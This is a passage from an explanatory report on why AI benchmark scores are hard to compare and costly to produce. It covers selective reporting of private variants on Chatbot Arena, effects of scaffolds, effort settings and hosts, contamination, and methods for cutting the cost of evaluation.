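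To check the method, the researchers used half of each benchmark's tasks to pick a winner and the other half to score it. Across 14 benchmarks, the correction reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 points to 0.73. But the method can only correct for competition among entries on the leaderboard. If a developer tested ten variants in private and submitted one, the other nine are not in the data, so resampling the tasks can't show how much luck contributed to the submitted variant's score.

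### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors enter a prompt, compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Its operator, LMArena, now called Arena, turns the votes into ratings. In early April 2025, the version of Meta's new Llama 4 on the site differed from the one people could download. Willison (2025) quotes LMArena's statement that Meta should have made it clearer that the version on the site was "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

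Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) published *The Leaderboard Illusion*, an audit of the site covering two million votes on 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. Both lead authors work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted the paper the same year.

To find private variants, the team collected random matchups from January to March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. They counted 27 from Meta, 10 from Google and none from academic labs. A separate leaderboard for image understanding had 16 more from Meta. These counts are approximate, because models don't always identify themselves correctly. Developers could see the results of all their variants and publish only the best one.

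The team also submitted variants of its own. Two identical copies of one small model received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model received 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* correctly replied that the 17-point gap between the identical copies is ordinary noise, because their confidence intervals overlap. If these are the usual 95% intervals, each rating has a standard error of about 11 points, and two identical models would differ by 12 points on average. The gap still illustrates how much a developer can gain by submitting the same model twice. The 38-point gap between the two different versions is about 2.2 standard errors and probably reflects a real difference.

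The two sides disagree most about how much private testing raises a rating. Singh and colleagues simulated the effect, but their figures conflict. The gain is about 100 points for 10 variants in a summary, but about 50 points for 20 variants in the main text. LMArena objected that the simulation assumed an arbitrary spread among variants, and put the gain at about 11 points for 50 variants with 3,000 votes.

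The best-of-*k* formula explains most of this disagreement. A gain of 11 points from 50 variants implies a standard deviation of about 5 points, which is close to what luck would produce with 3,000 votes. A gain of 50 points from 20 variants implies about 27 points, so the variants would have to differ a lot in how much voters like them. LMArena considers it good when developers find their best version, but a version that voters prefer is not necessarily more capable in general, as the customized Llama 4 shows. Luck alone probably adds 10 to 20 points, and the larger figures depend on differences between variants that outsiders can't observe.

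The audit found other inequalities:

- **Exposure.** On its busiest day, a model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of all matchups, compared with 3.3% for a model from Reka, a small startup. If such a tenfold difference lasted, the rarely shown model's rating would have an error about three times as large. LMArena says it shows the best models more often to improve the experience for visitors.
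- **Data.** Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data. To see what such data is worth, the team trained three copies of a model with different shares of it. On ArenaHard, a test built from 500 Arena prompts, the copy trained without Arena data beat a fixed opponent 23.5% of the time, and the copy trained on 70% Arena data 49.9%. Scores on MMLU did not improve. LMArena pointed out that a language model judges ArenaHard, so the result doesn't show how much a rating from human voters would rise.
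- **Retirement.** LMArena had nearly stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, but listed only 47 as retired. The share was 80% for proprietary models and 88% to 89% for open ones.

Retiring a model can bias its rating in either direction, because visitors' prompts change over time. Prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. For a model retired in 2023, the rating may therefore be too low if the model was multilingual, or too high if it was good only in English. In a simulation with four models, Singh and colleagues retired one just before the mix of tasks changed, and the ranking of all four came out differently.

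LMArena rejected the charge of favoritism. It said that any developer may test as many variants as capacity allows, under rules that have been public since March 2024. It also said that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. It did not give a comparable figure for Meta or Google, which had the most private variants in the audit.

Some rules changed afterwards. In its *Chatbot Arena Policy*, LMArena promised a public list of retired models from June 2025 and all the votes behind the leaderboard from July. According to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, since September 2025 a model first tested anonymously has carried a "preliminary" tag until it has enough new votes from after its release. New votes reduce the effect of luck on a model's score. If a variant wins with 1,000 votes and then collects 3,000 more, three-quarters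 of the excess due to luck disappears from its average.

Singh and colleagues had also asked Arena to set a strict limit on private variants, such as three at a time, and to publish every score permanently. Arena did neither. Its April 2026 rules still allow multiple private variants, whose results Arena shares only with the developer, and its *Leaderboard Changelog* lists no change through late October. The rules also mention releasing only "a fraction" of the data. Readers therefore can't tell whether a new model's rating is the only one its developer obtained or the best of 27.

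### Which gaps other scores can fill

Statisticians classify missing data by what makes a value go missing. Data are missing completely at random if pure chance decides. They are missing at random if the chance of a gap depends only on information the analyst has, such as a model's release date or its other scores. They are missing not at random if it also depends on the missing value itself. With *R* for the pattern of gaps, missing at random means

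P(*R* | observed scores, missing scores) = P(*R* | observed scores)

The term "missing at random" is a little misleading, because data that are missing at random can have a very regular pattern. For example, nobody runs GPT-2 on FrontierMath, but we can see why from its weak scores on other benchmarks.

Whether an analyst can estimate missing scores depends on why they are missing. In a made-up example, a model's other scores predict its result on a new benchmark with a typical error of 10 points. If testers run the benchmark only on models with strong earlier scores, the published results will be high, but the relationship between old and new scores will be intact, and an analyst can use it to estimate the missing results. If developers instead run the benchmark on every model and publish only the results that beat the prediction, the published results will average 8 points above the original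 prediction and the hidden ones 8 points below. An analyst who learns the relationship from the published results will then overestimate the hidden ones by 16 points on average.

The usual accuracy check is to hide some known scores and predict them from the rest. Zeng and Papailiopoulos did this with a median error of 4.6 points, which is a good result. But somebody had chosen to publish every score they hid, so the check doesn't show how well the method would predict results that developers kept to themselves.

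*An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) simulated all three kinds of gaps for statistical models of test results. The established software package mirt produced no estimates when data were missing not at random. The paper treated results lost to safety refusals, timeouts and usage limits as missing completely at random. Refusals probably don't fit that category, since they are more common on sensitive questions and among cautious models.

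| Gap | What it depends on | Can other scores fill it? |
|---|---|---|
| Weak old model never run on a hard benchmark | Its visible scores | Mostly |
| Old model withdrawn | Mainly its age, price and visible scores | Partly, if it has enough earlier scores |
| Developer hides a poor result | The hidden result | No |
| Private variants that lost | Their hidden results | No, and even their number is unknown |
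| Model too capable to release safely | The model's own capability | No, because it has no public scores |

Analysts can still estimate how large a hidden bias would have to be to change their conclusion. In the earlier example, where an index's pace doubles from 14 to 28 points a year, the faster pace adds 7 points over six months. Selective reporting could explain all of that extra gain only if it inflated scores by 7 points more at the end of the six months than at the start. That would require a large change in what developers publish, and analysts could look for signs of one.

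Testing a random sample of the empty cells would be more convincing. If testers ran 50 randomly chosen model-benchmark pairs and compared the results with the predictions, they could measure the average bias to within about 1.4 points, assuming the same typical error of 10 points. The sample would expose poor results that developers had left out. It could include only models that testers can still run, so the bias from withdrawn and unreleased models would remain unknown.

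## Why testers get different scores for the same model

A model's benchmark score depends partly on how the tester ran the test. The tester has to choose a prompt, a scaffold, an effort setting, a company to run the model and a way to grade the answers. In *Why benchmarking is hard*, Epoch AI goes through these choices and concludes that they make any two scores on the same benchmark hard to compare.

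### From the prompt to the grade

GPQA Diamond is about as simple as a benchmark can be. The tester sends a question, four possible answers and a short instruction. But the four widely used testing programs that Epoch AI compared all word the instruction differently, and their default temperatures, which control how randomly a model picks its words, range from 0 to 1. These differences matter little for current models. When Epoch AI varied the instruction and temperature for OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss, the average score ranged from 74% to 80%. With only 198 questions, a single run at 77% has a standard error of about 3 points, so chance could explain the whole range.

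Repeating a test reduces this noise. Testers usually run GPQA Diamond 8 to 32 times and average the results, while ARC Prize runs its benchmarks once. Artificial Analysis runs each test in its index one, three or five times, with more runs for most of the short tests. If a model solves 60% of the questions, one run has a standard error of 1.5 points on HLE-Diamond's 1,000 questions and 7.7 points on CritPt v2's 40 physics problems. Repeats remove only part of this error.

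The scaffold matters much more when a model has to work through a task in many steps. Epoch AI reports that switching scaffolds changed SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model. Scaffolds have the largest effect on weaker models, so a poor scaffold may exaggerate the leading model's advantage.

Web search can also undermine a test because a model may find the answers online, so testers have to keep updating their lists of blocked sites. Sometimes the computing environment doesn't work. OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks for its models o3 and o4-mini because of such problems. If a model solved 70% of those 477, its score on all 500 could be anywhere from 67% to 71%.

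Testers also limit how much text a model may produce, and an answer that breaks off early usually counts as wrong. Artificial Analysis lets reasoning models use as many tokens (words or parts of words) as their developers allow, but caps other models at 16,384. A spending limit has a similar effect if it cuts a test short. ARC Prize's policy limits each run to $10,000, but all 12 of its published GPT-6 Astra runs on ARC-AGI-3 cost more than $17,000. If testers enforce a limit for some models and waive it for others, the scores aren't comparable.

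The company that hosts the model can affect the score more than any of these. Anyone can host an open-weight model. When Epoch AI ran several of them on GPQA Diamond through different hosts, every model's score depended on the host. Some hosts rejected requests, returned empty answers or cut answers off earlier than advertised. The effort setting never reached one host, so gpt-oss performed the same there at all three effort levels. Epoch AI counted failed requests as wrong answers in this experiment, though it normally fixes such errors before publishing a score.

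Hosts had more trouble with the recent GLM-4.6 than with established models such as Qwen3. Developers and hosts fix most of these bugs over time, but testers want results right away. A new open-weight model's first score is therefore more likely to be too low than a later one. This bias affects the most recent points in a trend, where it could hide a speed-up.

Proprietary models have a similar problem, because developers offer more than one API, the interface through which other software uses a model. OpenAI reports gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from its newer interface. The Chinese developer MiniMax reports that scores on tau-bench, a test of customer service, differ by 23 percentage points between its own interface and the standard one.

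The last choice is the grader. A simple program can check multiple-choice answers, but many newer benchmarks need a language model to judge the work. On tau-bench, a second model plays the customer, and changing that model can change the score. Artificial Analysis uses judges from three developers on its test of office projects to reduce bias toward any one model family. It also assigns each pass-or-fail check to the same judge for every model. If a tester replaces a judge without regrading the old answers, the new judge may cause part of the next change in scores.

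### Low and maximum effort

The effort setting alone can make a leading model look mediocre. Artificial Analysis (2026) gives Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 35 on version 5 of its index at low effort, at $0.98 per task, and 58 at maximum effort, at $10.04 per task. The higher score was the best on the index when version 5 came out in October, while the lower one was a point below the score of Claude Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's small models, at maximum effort.

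Labels such as "high" and "max" don't refer to a fixed amount of reasoning. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that Google's model produced an average of 62,000 tokens per task at "high", its highest setting. GPT-6 Astra produced 27,000 at "max". Running every model at its highest setting is a clear rule, but it doesn't give them equal resources.

Rankings can depend on the effort level at which models are tested. Claude Fable 5.2 leads the index at maximum effort with 65 points, but *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that at xhigh, one level lower, it ties with its main rivals at 62.

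How much effort changes a model's score also depends on the questions. When Artificial Analysis moved from version 4.3 of its index to version 5, the gap between low and maximum effort grew from 20 to 29 points for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and from 10 to 20 for GPT-6.1 Sol. An analyst therefore can't work out a correction for effort on one benchmark and use it on another.

### Two setups for ARC-AGI-3

On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6.2 Astra scores 70.3% with the standard setup and 100% with one adapted to OpenAI's models. The standard setup lets the model keep notes between moves but discards the hidden reasoning behind its earlier moves. The adapted setup preserves that reasoning and summarizes it when it gets too long.

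OpenAI drew attention to this in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the model had to figure out each game again at every move. The official software also deleted the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI changed both settings and reran the 25 public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much output. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

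In September, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on both setups at every effort setting.

| Effort setting | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |

GPT-6 Astra got nearly full marks on the adapted setup even with no reasoning before each move, so the games themselves were not too hard for it. Its lower scores on the standard setup probably reflect how well it wrote down what it had learned and resumed from its own notes. That is a useful skill, but not quite what most people think of when they read that a model failed a reasoning test. It scored worse at low effort than with no reasoning at all, which may be partly chance because each score comes from a single run.

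The adapted setup also narrows the gap between the models' scores. Faisal reports that Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8% on the standard setup and 97.5% with an adapter. GPT-6.2 Astra's lead over it shrinks from 20.5 points on the standard setup to 2.5 with an adapter.

### How a better setup can look like faster progress

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that OpenAI declared the era of artificial general intelligence based on GPT-6 Astra's score of 99.9%. That is 92 points above the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored in July, less than two months earlier, but 37 of those points came from the change of setup. On the standard setup the gain was 55 points, which is still very large.

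A single change like this produces a jump on one date, which a careful analyst may notice. Gradual improvements are harder to spot. Suppose models gain 14 points a year on an index, and better scaffolds add 2 points in the first year and 9 in the second. The index rises by 16 points and then by 23, so progress appears to speed up even though the models improved at the same pace in both years. The same false speed-up appears if testers run older models at low effort to save money and newer ones at maximum effort.

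When testers switch to a new setup, they can run several models on both the old and the new one to see how the change affects scores. But one correction may not fit every model. The adapted ARC-AGI-3 setup added about 30 points for GPT-6.2 Astra, 48 for Gemini 4 Argon and 80 for GPT-6 Astra at low effort. Rerunning the older models on the new setup, if they are still available, is safer than correcting their old scores.

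Testers who want to measure how much work AI can do should include the extra gain from better scaffolds, because people who use AI benefit from them. But that gain is misleading if the question is whether the models themselves are improving faster, so testers have to keep the scaffold constant to answer it.

### One setup for all models or the best for each

Using one setup for every model makes comparisons simpler and leaves less room for tuning. ARC Prize wants its scores to reflect the model's own intelligence, not the work of engineers who built a system around it. The Decoder describes a test that supports this view. Claude Opus 4.6, using a hand-crafted scaffold, scored 97.1% on a game the scaffold's builders knew but 0% on an unfamiliar one. If a tester adjusts the scaffold for each model until the score stops rising, the result may mainly reflect how long the tester kept adjusting.

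A plain setup can also keep a benchmark useful for longer, because models don't reach the maximum score as quickly. Between September and November, OpenAI's best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 62.7% to 70.3% with the standard setup. With the adapted setup, it could rise only from 99.9% to 100%.

OpenAI makes the opposite case. It trains its models to use their earlier reasoning and preserves that reasoning in its own products, so a test that deletes it underestimates what customers get. OpenAI benefits from this argument, but the results support it, and Gemini 4 Argon also improved a lot with an adapter. Underestimates are especially bad for safety testing, which aims to find out what a model could do for a skilled user.

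An identical setup can also favor some models. ARC Prize defended its standard setup as the fairest basis for comparison, but The Decoder noted a dispute over whether it relied on an older OpenAI-style interface without features that Claude's interface already had. Artificial Analysis promises identical conditions, but uses a different temperature when a developer recommends one and a different token limit for each reasoning model. These exceptions are sensible because strictly equal settings would cut off only some models' answers.

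A fixed setup is better for measuring a trend as long as its error stays constant. But the error may grow as developers design models for features that the fixed setup lacks. Testers can check this by also running some models on their best setup and tracking the gap between the two scores. ARC Prize now reports both kinds of score for ARC-AGI-3 and labels each one.

### Contamination and practice

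Keeping the test setup constant doesn't prevent contamination, which occurs when test questions or their answers were in a model's training data. The model can then recall an answer without working it out. If a model would otherwise solve 60% of the questions and has memorized a random tenth of them, it scores 60 + 0.1 × 40 = 64%. Newer models are more exposed to an old public benchmark because people have had more time to post and discuss its questions. The bias therefore tends to grow over time, which makes progress look faster than it is.

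Developers can search their training data for test questions. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks to find identical passages, near-duplicates and tasks with similar meaning. A check like this doesn't cover the data used earlier to train the underlying model. Outsiders usually can't repeat it for a commercial model, because they don't have the training data.

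A model can also gain an advantage without seeing any test questions, by practicing the kind of work that a benchmark contains. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) describes this as training on the test task. For example, a developer might train a model on thousands of new school word problems before testing it on GSM8K. This isn't cheating, and the model may really get better at word problems. But if it outscores an older model, that doesn't show it is more capable in general, because the older model may have had less practice.

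Searching for copied questions doesn't show whether a model has practiced the skill a benchmark tests. The 1,535 tasks in the contamination check were meant to make models better at working in a terminal, where users type commands to a computer, and the benchmarks included three versions of Terminal-Bench, which tests the same skill. One solution is to give every model the same practice before the test. Researchers can do this with open-weight models, but generally not with proprietary models that developers have withdrawn, so it can't correct the early part of most trends.

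### Private and renewed questions

The main defense against contamination is to keep the questions secret. Artificial Analysis now bases 60% of its index on benchmarks with private questions or answers. Secrecy doesn't prevent practice on similar tasks, though, and mistakes are harder to find because outsiders can't check private questions. When Artificial Analysis revised AA-Omniscience, its largely private test of knowledge, it corrected ambiguous and wrong questions, removed others and added new ones. Scores fell by 2 points on average.

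It helps when testers are at least partly open about their tests. Artificial Analysis publishes a sample of AA-Omniscience questions chosen to give similar results to the private ones. ARC Prize publishes some of its games and recordings of how models played them. Three outside academics review ARC Prize's methods, but they don't check every result.

Questions don't stay completely secret once testing starts, because the tester has to send them to the developer's servers. ARC Prize requires developers not to keep the data, but calls the set "semi-private" because some may still leak over time. It also compares scores on public and semi-private tasks. On ARC-AGI-3, it expects models to do worse on the public games because they are harder, but GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones. Familiarity with the public games could explain this, but so could chance,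 since there are only 25 of them.

Replacing the questions regularly limits the damage from leaks, but it interrupts the series of comparable scores. The scores of three leading models changed within a month when Artificial Analysis introduced version 5 of its index.

| Model | Previous version | Version 5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (max) | 53 | 57 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol (max) | 52 | 55 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 53 | 50 |

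GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon went from a tie to a 7-point gap. The best proprietary model's lead over the best open-weight family grew from 3 points to 12. Neither change means that a model got better or worse.

Testers get different scores partly because new versions of a benchmark often leave out easy questions. For CritPt v2, Artificial Analysis dropped 30 of the 70 problems because seven frontier models had solved them on every attempt. GPT-6 Astra scores 72% on the remaining 40, and Claude Opus 5.5 scores 61%. If both can solve all 30 dropped problems, they would score about 84% and 78% on the full set, and the gap between them would shrink from 11 points to 6.

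Frequent testing makes it harder to keep a test secret, because each new developer that runs it could leak it. ARC Prize says it doesn't test every model because of cost, staff time and the need to limit exposure.

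## What frequent testing costs and how far the cost can be cut

Cost limits how many models testers can cover and how often. The cost of a round of testing is roughly the product of six factors:

cost = models × benchmarks × settings × tasks per benchmark × repeats × cost per task

A setting here is one combination of scaffold and effort level. The factors multiply, so doubling the number of models and running every test twice quadruples the cost.

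### The bill for nine models on nine benchmarks

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), run by a team at Princeton University, tests agents, which are models that use a scaffold to work through a task in many steps. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports that 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks cost about $40,000. Each run is one attempt at one task, so the average attempt cost about $1.84.

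Eight of the nine benchmarks have 1,084 tasks in total, so a single pass by nine models takes roughly 10,000 runs. The team did about twice that many, mainly because it ran many models with two scaffolds or at two effort settings. The team ran each task only once per setting.

*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) compiles HAL's costs for testing one agent on one benchmark. Six of the benchmarks are shown here.

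| Benchmark | What agents do | Tasks | Median cost | Highest cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online Mind2Web | Use live websites | 300 | $276 | $1,610 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Fix problems in real software | 50 | $163 | $1,600 |
| GAIA | Answer questions with web research | 165 | $140 | $2,829 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | Reproduce results of research papers | 45 | $66 | $510 |
| USACO | Solve programming-contest problems | 307 | $56 | $276 |
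| TAU-bench Airline | Handle customer service | 50 | $22 | $180 |

A few expensive agents account for much of the bill. On GAIA, the most expensive agent cost 20 times as much as the median. Leaving out such agents saves the most money, but they often use the frontier models needed to track progress. The HAL team once skipped Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web, where it expected to pay about $20,000, and ran the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4 instead.

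Spending more on a test doesn't reliably lead to a better score. On Online Mind2Web, Sonnet 4 with one scaffold scored 40% and cost $1,577 to test, while GPT-5 with another scored 42% and cost $171. In 21 of 36 comparisons, a higher effort setting did not improve accuracy. Some of the spending is therefore avoidable, but testers usually can't tell which part until they have paid for it.

HAL economized most on repeats, running everything once. Ghosh, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*, calculate that running everything eight times would raise the bill from $40,000 to about $320,000. Single runs leave a lot of doubt. HAL's two best scores on SWE-bench Verified Mini, 72% and 68%, differ by two tasks out of 50. Averaging eight runs would reduce the effect of random variation between runs on a score by a factor of √8, or about 2.8.

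Repeats also show how reliable an agent is. According to Ghosh and colleagues, performance on TAU-bench can drop from 60% on a single run to 25% when an agent has to succeed eight times in a row. If every task had the same 60% chance of success, the eight-run figure would be 1.7%. Agents must therefore be solving some tasks nearly every time and others only occasionally, which a single run can't reveal.

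In mid-November 2026, a notice on Princeton University's *HAL* website still said that the team had paused adding new models to focus on measuring reliability. By then the project had made 26,597 runs, and the newest model among its top results was Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025. Money spent on measuring reliability can't be spent on adding models, although the notice doesn't mention money. Running nine models eight times each costs as much as running 72 models once.

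HAL spent about $4,400 per model. At that rate, testing 40 new models a year would cost about $178,000 if each test were run once and $1.4 million if each were run eight times.

### From less than a cent to thousands of dollars

Testing used to be much cheaper per task. In the Stanford project of 2022, Liang and colleagues sent 17.4 million queries to the models. This took about 19,500 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) in addition to the $38,000 in fees. Ghosh and colleagues put the total at roughly $100,000, or about 0.6 cents per query. An average HAL run cost some 300 times as much as one of these queries. Fees already varied widely between models in 2022, from $85 for a small OpenAI coding model to $10,926 for AI21's largest model.

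Short tasks are still cheap enough to repeat many times. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) describes an experiment in which 20 models answered every question in four 30-question mathematics benchmarks 80 times, for a total of 192,000 runs. The experiment took 7,445 GPU-hours. That would cost about $18,600, or 10 cents per run, at the $2.50 an hour that Ghosh and colleagues assume for a powerful Nvidia processor. The least efficient model needed 18 times as many GPU-hours as the most efficient one for the same questions.

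Current frontier models cost much more. In late October 2026, before Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra came out, Artificial Analysis published the cost per task for ten leading models on its index. Costs ranged from $0.96 for GPT-6.1 Terra to $13.04 for Claude Fable 5.1, both at maximum effort. GPT-6.1 Sol scored only 3 points less than the leader, Claude Opus 5.5, and cost $1.27, about an eighth as much. A tester who needs only a rough idea of the frontier could save a lot by testing Sol instead of Opus 5.5, but would miss the highest score.

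On the hardest benchmarks, testing one model can now cost more than all of HAL. ARC Prize's 12 published runs of GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 cost over $204,000 in total. FrontierCode 2.0 has 132 tasks, and Artificial Analysis runs each one three times. At the average costs Franzen reports for Fable 5.2, these 396 runs would cost about $2,700 at High effort and $17,700 at Max.

Some benchmarks are expensive because agents have to do real research. On PaperBench, an agent tries to replicate 20 machine-learning papers. Ghosh and colleagues estimate that one evaluation costs about $9,500, including more than $1,300 for a language model to grade the work. On MLE-Bench, an agent trains its own models for 75 data-science competitions. At 24 hours per competition, one pass takes 1,800 GPU-hours, and running the agent itself costs extra.

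### Two opposite price trends

Testing can get cheaper or more expensive over time, depending on whether testers choose models that reach a fixed score or follow the frontier. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) studied both cases with data from April 2024 to November 2025. It multiplied the number of tokens each model used in Epoch AI's tests by the lowest price per token available at the time, then fitted an equation relating the logarithm of this cost to the model's score and the date.

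For models that offered the best score for their price, the cost of reaching a fixed score fell about 5- to 10-fold a year.

| Benchmark | Annual fall in cost at a fixed score | 90% confidence interval | Price records |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 | 53 |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 | 42 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32.2 | 13 |

The SWE-bench Verified result is weak because its interval extends below 1, meaning the data are also compatible with a rising cost. When the researchers included models that were poor value for money, the declines were smaller, at 3.8-fold for GPQA Diamond and 7-fold for OTIS Mock AIME.

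Over the same period, the cost of running the model with the best score rose 3- to 18-fold a year. This range is rough because only five to seven models set a record on each benchmark. Both trends can hold at once. For example, if computation gets ten times cheaper but the next record takes a hundred times as much of it, a record-setting run costs ten times as much as before.

If a run of today's best model costs $1,000 and both trends continue, a year from now some model will get the same score for $100 to $200, and a run of the new best model will cost $3,000 to $18,000. Across all the models in the data, the cost of testing stayed flat or increased. Gundlach and colleagues attribute this to larger models and longer reasoning.

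An old frontier model usually costs about as much to run on a given benchmark as it did at launch, because developers of proprietary models rarely change a model's price per token after release. The researchers found only one case in their data, though HAL's team mentions another large cut, of 80% for OpenAI's o3. The cost of reaching a fixed score falls mostly because new models match the old ones for less. Cheap new models of similar ability can help establish how hard a new benchmark is, but they can't extend its trend into the past.

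### Staff, access and time

Before the HAL team built shared software for running tests, setting up a single benchmark could take a person-week. The software spreads the work over hundreds of virtual machines, because running the tasks one after another could take weeks. It also needs constant repair. An update to OpenAI's interface broke several scaffolds, and a widely used software library at first lacked support for GPT-5's reasoning. Such problems often appear when a new model is released, which is also when people want its scores.

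Mistakes can also waste money. One scaffold for TAU-bench contained tasks from the benchmark as examples. The HAL team discovered this only after paying for the runs, and had to discard the results.

Axios reported short testing windows and strict usage limits, which restrict what testers can do even if they have the money. Suppose a benchmark suite has 1,000 tasks that take 20 minutes each. With 100 tasks running at the same time, the suite takes a little over three hours. If the usage limit allows only five at a time, it takes almost three days, and eight repeats would take 22 days.

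Building a hard benchmark can cost more than running it. A company asked the testing firm EquiStamp for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, in which models have to find serious software vulnerabilities that nobody has published. EquiStamp head Chris Canal told Axios that buying information about one such vulnerability can cost $50,000 to $100,000. Ten such tasks would cost up to $1 million before anyone tested a model.

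Developers sometimes cover part of the cost of testing. OpenAI and Google, for example, gave HAL free credits to run their models. Such credits make independent testing cheaper, but they give the companies influence over which tests an outside group can afford.

### Fewer and better-chosen questions

The simplest way to save money is to ask fewer questions. Many questions in a large benchmark are redundant, because models that get one right also tend to get certain others right. A method called tinyBenchmarks uses this pattern in four steps:

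1. Collect the answers of many models to every question.
2. Group questions that the same models tend to get right or wrong.
3. Pick one typical question from each group, and give it more weight if the group is large.
4. Run a new model on these questions only, and estimate its full score from the results.

The method can also use item response theory, a statistical technique from educational testing, to describe the questions and refine the estimate. Ghosh and colleagues report that the method cut MMLU from 14,000 questions to 100, with an error of about 2%.

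Most of this 140-fold saving probably comes from MMLU having far more questions than testers need to place a model within 2 points, rather than from the clever selection. If a model's true score is between 50% and 80%, a random sample of 250 to 400 questions would also estimate it with an average error of about 2 points. Random sampling alone would cut the number of questions 35- to 56-fold, and choosing them well reduces it by a further factor of roughly 2.5 to 4.

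Scores with an error of 2 points can't reliably separate two leading models that are one point apart. They are still useful for tracking a trend that rises 14 points a year, especially if the saving lets testers cover many more models.

### Cheap screening first

Testers can also vary how much they test each model. Flash-HELM, a procedure based on the Stanford benchmark suite, first gives every model a rough test that takes little computation, then tests only the top candidates more thoroughly. According to Ghosh and colleagues, its developers found that it gave nearly the same ranking with 100 to 200 times less computation.

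Testers save less if they want full results for the top models. Suppose a rough test costs 1% as much as a full one. Screening 100 models then costs as much as one full test, and fully testing the top ten adds the cost of ten more. The total is the cost of 11 full tests instead of 100, or about a ninth as much.

Screening works well for finding the best model but less well for measuring a trend over several benchmarks. It gives weaker models only rough scores, and those scores help establish how hard each benchmark is. A tester could reduce this problem and keep most of the saving by also giving full tests to a few weaker models.

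### Letting earlier answers decide the next question

Adaptive testing chooses questions separately for each model. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) tried this on a complete set of results for 65 models on 109,564 questions from 163 tasks in 27 benchmarks. In each trial, they used 55 models to learn about the questions and the other ten to test the method.

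The full results of the 55 models show how difficult each question is and which abilities it measures. The method starts by treating a new model as average in every ability and picks the question whose answer would most improve the predictions of the model's other scores. After each answer, the method updates its estimate of the model's abilities and picks the next question. A strong model soon gets hard questions, because its answers to easy ones are predictable and add little information.

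After 16 questions, the average error in the predicted scores was less than 7 percentage points across 112 tasks that the new model had not attempted. After 128 questions, it was still just under 6 points.

The researchers also accounted for the length of the questions and answers, because questions in one hard reasoning task used 60 times as many tokens as those in an easy one. When the method divided the expected information from each question by its expected token count, it needed 22,000 tokens to bring the error down to 7 points, compared with 141,000 without this step. Simply choosing the questions that used the fewest tokens didn't work well.

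These savings don't account for the initial testing. The 55 models had to answer about six million questions before the method could select 16 for a new model. A tester can spread this work over many later models, but only while the questions remain useful.

It is also uncertain how well the method would work at the frontier. The researchers split the models at random, so the ten test models were about as capable on average as the other 55, but a new frontier model may be more capable than any model used to calibrate the questions. The main analysis also leaves out reasoning models, which now lead the field, although a preliminary analysis suggests that the method works for them too.

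### Why agents offer smaller savings

For agents, Ndzomga proposes a much simpler rule. The tester runs five to ten agents on the whole benchmark, then keeps only the tasks that 30% to 70% of them solved. Tasks that nearly all or nearly no agents solve give little information about which agent is better. If *p* is the share of agents that solve a task, the information from one attempt is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*). That product is 0.25 when half the agents solve the task, 0.21 when 30% do, and less than 0.05 when 5% do.

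The rule removed 44% to 70% of the tasks on each of seven benchmarks, a 1.8- to 3.3-fold saving. In total, 373 of 1,006 tasks remained. The rule couldn't be used on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, because only four of its 65 tasks were in the middle range.

Ghosh and colleagues round the saving for agents to between 2- and 3.5-fold, and contrast it with the 100- to 200-fold savings on static tests, where a model only answers questions. Much of the difference comes from the size of the original tests. MMLU has thousands of questions, while SWE-bench Verified Mini has 50 tasks, too few to cut a hundredfold. Selecting which tasks to keep saves about as much for agents as the factor of 2.5 to 4 estimated above for MMLU.

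Agent tasks also predict each other poorly. Ndzomga measured how strongly the results on two tasks correlate across agents, and found averages from 0.30 on Terminal-Bench 2.0 down to 0.03 on Online Mind2Web. If the average correlation between tasks is *ρ*, the total scores on two separate sets of *k* similar tasks should have a correlation of about

*kρ* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

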